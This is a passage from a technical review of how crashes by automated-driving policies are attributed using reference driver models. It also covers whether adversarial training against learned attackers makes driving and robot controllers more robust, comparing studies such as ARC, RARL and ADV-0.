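Of the 362 attributable crashes on city streets, Xiao and colleagues classed 129 as easy, meaning that the reference driver needed no more than comfortable braking to avoid them. These are stronger evidence of a fault in the policy than crashes that a careful driver could barely have avoided.

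However, the attributable share reflects the attacker more than the policy. Replacing the policy with two others hardly changed the share, which was 87.8% and 86.0% for the replacements. The published counts imply 408 crashes for the original policy and about 180 and 315 for the replacements. If all three drove the same scenes, the first replacement crashed less than half as often as the original, but the attributable share does not show this difference.

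Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a minimum. If a reference driver that can only brake avoids a crash, then somebody could have avoided it. If the reference driver crashes, another driver might still have escaped by braking earlier or steering. In symbols, for any set of crashes,

$$\text{avoided by the reference} \;\le\; \text{avoidable by braking} \;\le\; \text{avoidable by any means}.$$

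This helps to explain the low figure for roundabouts, where cars often meet at an angle and braking is less useful.

The argument is sound, but the rerun may not satisfy its conditions. As published, the rerun subtracts the reference driver's braking from the speed at which the policy originally drove. If the policy was already braking at 4 m/s² and the reference driver adds 6, the car slows at 10 m/s², far above the model's intended limit. The reference driver then avoids some crashes with the help of the policy's braking, which would make the attributable share too high.

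### How careful is the careful driver?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first study to compare the regulation's two driver models with people in real emergencies. It used 38 near-crashes from American roads in which a slower car cut in front of a volunteer, who braked and avoided a collision. The volunteers' cars carried cameras and radar. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed each near-crash, removed the volunteer's braking, and had each model respond instead.

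In the cases where the Japanese model braked, it braked later than the human 79% of the time, and a median of half a second later overall. It crashed in three of the 38 near-crashes. In 14 of the 38, the cars would not have touched even if the driver had done nothing, so the model failed in three of the 24 cases that needed a response. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model does not account for that speed, and its delay is always the same.

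The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 74% of the 38 cases. Across all 38, it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier. In five cases the gap was more than two seconds, and once the model braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect it reacts to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore.

The human drivers have a perfect record because the researchers left out crashes when they chose the cases. Two thirds of these drivers were under 35, so they were probably not unusually careful, which makes the Japanese model's three crashes harder to excuse.

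In the CARS results, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 88.7% of the crashes, but it may have avoided some by braking before a careful person would have seen any reason to. The Japanese model avoided 79.7%, and may have failed to avoid some of the rest because it braked later than a careful person would have. A regulator who uses a reference driver that reacts too slowly will excuse crashes that people avoid, while one who uses a reference driver that brakes too early will demand more than a careful human could do.

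### Two sudden cut-ins

A sudden cut-in shows how much the tests can differ. Suppose a policy drives at 20 m/s, and a car travelling at 10 m/s in the next lane starts to swerve into the policy's lane, moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres wide. The policy doesn't react and crashes. In one version, the other car is 22 metres ahead when it starts to swerve, and in the other it is 15 metres ahead.

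The Japanese model starts to brake 1.4 seconds after the swerve begins. By then the gap has shrunk by 14 metres, to 8 metres in the first version and 1 metre in the second. The model needs about 9.5 metres to lose the extra speed, so it crashes in both versions. The Fuzzy Safety Model starts to brake after 0.75 seconds, with 14.5 metres left in the first version and 7.5 in the second. It needs about 10.7 metres at its maximum braking, so it has enough room only in the first version.

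The regulation also has an explicit rule for cut-ins. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision when the time left before impact exceeds

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. The clock starts when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before braking and then enough time to brake at 6 m/s². With a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The time left is about 1.4 seconds in the version with 22 metres and 0.7 seconds in the one with 15.

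| Test | Swerve starts 22 m ahead | Swerve starts 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fault categories | Policy at fault | Policy at fault |
| Room to escape | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Japanese model | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Attributable | Not attributable |
| The regulation's cut-in rule | Policy must avoid it | Policy is excused |

If only the policy's own lane counts, the test for room to escape classes both versions of the crash as avoidable, because that lane was still clear at some point in the last two seconds, even though the driver had no reason to brake then. Only the Fuzzy Safety Model and the cut-in rule give different results for the two versions, and they agree with each other on both. The Japanese model classes a crash as unavoidable even though another part of the same regulation requires the system to avoid it.

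None of the tests reliably detects the fault when a policy brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind. Under the fault categories, the policy is not to blame because the other car was behind. The rerun in CARS also misses the fault, because the reference driver can only slow the car further, so it repeats the needless braking and is hit too. The test for room to escape may label the crash avoidable, but only because the road ahead was clear, not because the braking was needless.

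### A human standard for a faster machine

A reference driver may also be too lenient a standard for a machine that reacts faster than people do. In the cut-in at 15 metres, both human models crash. A machine that started braking 0.3 seconds after the swerve began would still have a gap of 12 metres, and with the same brakes as the Fuzzy Safety Model it would slow to the other car's speed before hitting it. If it crashed anyway, comparing it with the reference drivers would not count the crash as a fault, even though the machine could have prevented it.

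Regulators can reasonably reply that they need a standard that is the same for every car and that manufacturers know in advance. If each system were judged against the best it could do, a company that fitted better sensors would be blamed for more crashes than one that fitted worse sensors. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the reference driver as a minimum that an automated vehicle is supposed to beat. The regulation goes further by requiring the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

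The reply supports a fixed standard, but not necessarily one based on human drivers. A regulator could set the delay at 0.3 seconds as easily as at 0.75. Deciding what the system should react to is harder. A car that brakes within 0.3 seconds of every sideways movement would often brake for drivers who are only wandering within their lane, putting the car behind at risk each time.

For a developer looking for faults, the better comparison is between the policy that crashed and a new policy with the same sensors and brakes, trained against the same attacker. The developer doesn't need a standard that is fair to competing manufacturers.

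## Does training against an adversarial agent make controllers safer?

Training against an adversary has made several controllers more reliable in simulation, and it helped a humanoid robot stay upright on real stairs. But the results depend heavily on the adversary. One driving policy became much easier to force into a crash after training against a single unchanging attacker. The same policy crashed 90% less often under attack after training against 25 attackers that kept learning.

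### A disturbance that learns

Engineers design controllers using a model of the machine, and the model is never exact. A pendulum that is heavier than the model assumes moves as though something were pushing on a lighter one. Control theorists therefore treat errors in the model as disturbances, and look for the controller that copes best with the worst of them. In reinforcement learning, a second player learns to choose the disturbances while the controller learns to withstand them. The objective has the same form as the one for training a team against a traitor:

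$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big].$$

The controller's policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a_t$, and the adversary's policy $\rho$ chooses the disturbance $w_t$. The disturbance needs a limit, because an adversary that could push with any force would always win.

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea from control theory into reinforcement learning in 2000. They added $\kappa^2 \lVert w_t \rVert^2$ to the reward that the adversary tries to minimise, where $w_t$ is the adversary's push. This term penalises the adversary more for stronger pushes, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Their controller learned to swing up a 1 kg pendulum and could then swing up a 3 kg one with thirty times the friction. A controller trained without an adversary failed with the heavier pendulum, though it needed fewer swings with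 the original.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues used neural networks for both players. Their method, RARL, alternates between training the controller against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen controller. In five simulated tasks, the adversary pushed on chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet. The resulting controllers generally coped better with changes in mass and friction. Even without disturbances, the best one earned 8% more reward than an ordinary controller on a two-legged walker and 7% more on a running robot, with almost no difference on the other three tasks.

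### Two cars and one loss

The adversary in those studies is a force acting on the machine. In *ARC*, by Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), it is another driver. They started from the imitation policy that had crashed so often behind a hostile lead car. They kept the limits on that car's acceleration and kept its speed between 12 and 30 m/s, the range in which the policy had crashed most.

Both cars train on a single loss, $L$. The lead car adjusts its network to minimise $L$, which makes it repeat actions that brought the follower dangerously close. The follower needs no reward of its own because it adjusts its network to maximise $L$. It can do this because the lead car's network receives the follower's action as an input, which lets the algorithm calculate how a different action by the follower would have changed the loss.

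A second term keeps the follower close to its original driving. The follower minimises

$$-L + \lambda\, \lvert a - a_0 \rvert,$$

where $a$ is its action and $a_0$ is the action that the original policy would have taken in the same situation. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the original.

The follower trained in several copies of the simulation at once, each with its own lead car. The lead cars learned separately, so they could find different tactics. $L$ is a training signal, not a count of crashes, so the follower might have learned to raise it without driving more safely. Kuutti and colleagues therefore froze each finished follower and trained five new attackers against it, each for 2,500 drives.

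| Training of the follower | Average headway in ordinary driving | Crashes in ordinary driving | Crashes per 2,500 drives with a new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed attacker, $\lambda = 0$ | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed attacker | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning attacker | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning attackers | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 learning attackers | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
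| 25 learning attackers | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning attackers | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

With 25 attackers in training, crashes fell from 32% of drives to 3%. Ordinary driving hardly changed, with the smallest gap going from 23.8 metres to 23.6.

The 3% is slightly optimistic, because it is the best result from five settings and the same test was also used to choose the best setting. In the 2020 experiments by Kuutti and colleagues, the policy trained by reinforcement learning never crashed in this speed range, even without adversarial training. That policy had more information, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but a developer might gain as much from a better policy as from adversarial training of a weak one.

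### Attacks as a curriculum

*Evaluation as Evolution*, in which Guo and colleagues attacked three driving policies with small groups of cars, also used the attacks to improve one of them. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The current policy drives through a scene, and the program estimates how close each pair of cars comes to a collision.
2. It picks out the cars that keep appearing in the most dangerous groups. A language model then rejects those that could not plausibly interfere, such as parked cars.
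3. A diffusion model trained on traffic generates new movements for the remaining cars. The program steers them towards a crash but penalises movements unlike those of normal traffic.
4. The policy learns from the resulting scenes, and the next round begins with a stronger attack.

On the scenes used for tuning, the policy's failure rate fell by 100% at attack strength 1 and by 43% at strength 2. On held-out scenes, it fell by 30% to 37.5%. This suggests that the policy did more than memorise the tuning scenes, though the same generator produced the attacks on both sets.

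These percentages may be based on only a few crashes. Apart from the 100%, they are very close to 3/7, 3/10 and 3/8, as they would be if the number of failures had fallen by three from initial totals of seven, ten and eight. The policy was also a rule-based planner, so the result is weak evidence of how well the curriculum would work for a large neural network.

### Making a humanoid fall

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained a walking policy in simulation, then trained an attacker to make the robot fall. The attacker could alter the robot's sensor readings, map of the ground, actions, and joint torques within fixed limits. It earned reward when the robot fell, tilted, or moved in ways that usually precede a fall.

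The attacker was also penalized for each step on which it interfered, so it learned to attack only when the robot was vulnerable. It did nothing on flat ground, but when the robot prepared to climb a stair, the attacker interfered briefly and the robot fell. Training then alternated between the attacker and the robot's controller, with one policy frozen while the other learned.

For comparison, the researchers trained another robot policy with domain randomisation, a standard method that varies conditions at random. The random disturbances had the same form and size limits as the attacker's. These are the success rates in simulation:

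| Training of the robot | Success with random disturbances | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Training with random disturbances taught the robot to handle them, but it still failed against an attacker. The 95.7% figure may overstate how well adversarial training works, because Zhang and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished policy.

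The trials on a real robot are better evidence, because no attacker took part and the hazards were ones a robot would normally meet. The researchers ran each policy 20 times on each of five surfaces (stairs, slopes, gravel, sand and grass). The adversarially trained policy crossed the stairs in 85% of trials and the slopes in 90%, compared with 45% and 55% for the policy trained with random disturbances. Across all five surfaces, it succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the other policy. That difference is too large to be chance variation between trials, but the researchers appear to have tested only one trained policy of each kind, and another training run might give a different result.

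A second study, *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), found a smaller effect. A two-legged robot pushed by an outside force stayed up for an average of 4.77 seconds with a simplified model of its leg linkages, 8.48 seconds with an accurate model, and 9.71 seconds with the accurate model and adversarial training. The better model added about three times as much time as adversarial training.

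### Beating only the attacker one knows

A controller can defeat the attacker it trains against just by learning that attacker's habits. In ARC, for example, with the imitation term in place, a follower trained against a fixed attacker crashed in 99.6% of drives with new attackers. It also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, where the original policy had not crashed at all. The follower did better when the single attacker also learned, but it was still more vulnerable than before training.

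*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may then topple when the wind stops or comes from the south. An adversary that constantly changes direction at random doesn't solve this, because the gusts cancel out and the robot never has to withstand a steady wind from an unknown side. With several adversaries, each with its own strategy, the robot does face steady winds without knowing which side they will come from.

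In tests on simulated robots, the adversary's action was added to the controller's own. Controllers trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while controllers trained against three did well against almost all of them. The same pattern appeared when the mass and friction of a one-legged hopping robot were changed. On the final set of changes, its average reward was 472 with no adversary in training, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. On an earlier set, it did slightly worse after training against one adversary than after training against none. The gains on two other robots were much smaller, at most 15%.

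Adding adversaries helps only up to a point. The hopping robot's results were best with three adversaries, and ARC's with 25. Both groups suggest this is because they kept the total amount of training constant, so each adversary got less training as the number grew. When 50 adversaries share 2,500 drives, each gets only about 50, which is too few to learn effective attacks.

Controllers can also overfit to the strength of an attack. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained at one constant strength withstood attacks of that strength but did not cope well with much weaker or stronger ones. Training at randomly varied strengths protected policies over a wider range.

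*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* provides the best evidence that a defence can carry over to unfamiliar attackers. It trained driving policies against its own attack, ADV-0, then tested them against three others, CAT, SAGE and Heuristic. The table gives crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic |
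|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Against CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Against ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Training against ADV-0 cut crashes by 22% to 30% in every column. The gain was not largest against ADV-0 itself, which suggests that the policies became better drivers in general rather than just learning to beat that attack. They still crashed in more than a fifth of scenes under every attack. The method also cut crashes for the two planners that had learned from recorded driving, by 26% for PlanTF and 23% for SMART.

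Results for physical disturbances are less consistent. In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), controllers trained against a pushing adversary also handled changes in mass that were absent from training, but better in some tasks than in others.

### Twenty-one seconds behind the car ahead

One follower in the ARC experiments, trained against a fixed attacker without the imitation term, never crashed under attack. It stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car in front, which is too far back to count as following, yet a ranking by crashes alone would put it first. The simulation had no other drivers, but on a real highway they would keep moving into the gap.

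The imitation term fixes this, but it probably also pulls the follower back towards the original policy's tendency to speed up behind a braking car, because it applies in dangerous situations as well as ordinary ones. Applying the term only in ordinary traffic might prevent more of the remaining crashes, but Kuutti and colleagues did not try this.

Constant attacks also seem to encourage caution, since they give a robot reason to walk defensively all the time. Zhang and colleagues compared their selective attacker with one that interfered at every step. As they made the attacks stronger, robots trained under constant attack got worse at undisturbed walking much faster than robots trained under selective attack.

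Adversarial training does not always make policies overcautious, though. Policies trained with ADV-0 completed 74% of their routes in recorded traffic, up from 69%, whereas an overcautious driver would have covered less distance. They also drove more smoothly in dangerous scenes taken from real recordings. When the other cars in these scenes could react, the share of scenes with a near miss fell from 90% to 63%.

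The evidence from *Evaluation as Evolution* is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues report that their policy's mean acceleration in new scenes fell by 98% at one attack strength and 131% at the other, and they conclude that the policy became more conservative. But the size of an acceleration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figures may count braking as negative. They may instead show a loss of comfort, which would mean the policy was driving more abruptly.

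### Attackers that are too weak or too strong

A controller may score well against its training adversary only because that adversary is weak, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out. By the end of ARC's training with 25 attackers, the attackers' average reward had settled at about 0.5 per step, which is what a lead car gets when the follower stays its normal two seconds behind. The follower therefore looked almost impossible to attack, but new attackers with more training still made the follower crash in 3% of drives.

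Zhang and colleagues argue that zero-sum training is prone to this problem because nothing guarantees that the attacker keeps improving, so they used the difference objective from two-player contests instead. They did not compare their attacker with one trained with a zero-sum objective, so we can't tell how much the change helped.

Making the attacker as strong as possible creates the opposite problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary kept a simulated walker close to the ground, where it had little chance to learn to walk. Their remedy is to give the adversary the reward

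$$r_{adv} = -\big(r + R(s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the walker's reward and $R(s)$ is a measure of risk that grows as the walker sinks or loses its balance. The adversary therefore loses reward when the walker is already in trouble, and learns to ease off. The walker earned more, and its results varied less between runs, than with an adversary that ignored risk. When the researchers instead made the adversary attack harder in risky states, training became unstable.

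This is consistent with the humanoid study, where the attacker did the most good by striking at vulnerable moments, because practice is useful when the robot has a better action available. A robot about to climb a stair can still save itself by stepping differently, while one that is already toppling often can't.

Driving policies need the same balance. ADV-0 normally chooses harmful paths more often than mild ones. The policies learned less when it always chose the most harmful path, and also when it chose almost at random. The right setting probably differs from task to task.

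A developer can check whether the training adversary was too weak by freezing the finished controller and training new attackers against it, as Kuutti and colleagues did. Czempin and Gleave measure robustness by how much training a new attacker needs before it can exploit the victim. In their two simple games, victims that had trained against larger populations of opponents took longer to exploit. ARC also improved robustness by this measure. New attackers needed an average of 1,146 drives to cause their first crash, nearly five times the 245 needed against the original policy. At five minutes a drive, 1,146 drives is still only about four days of simulated driving.
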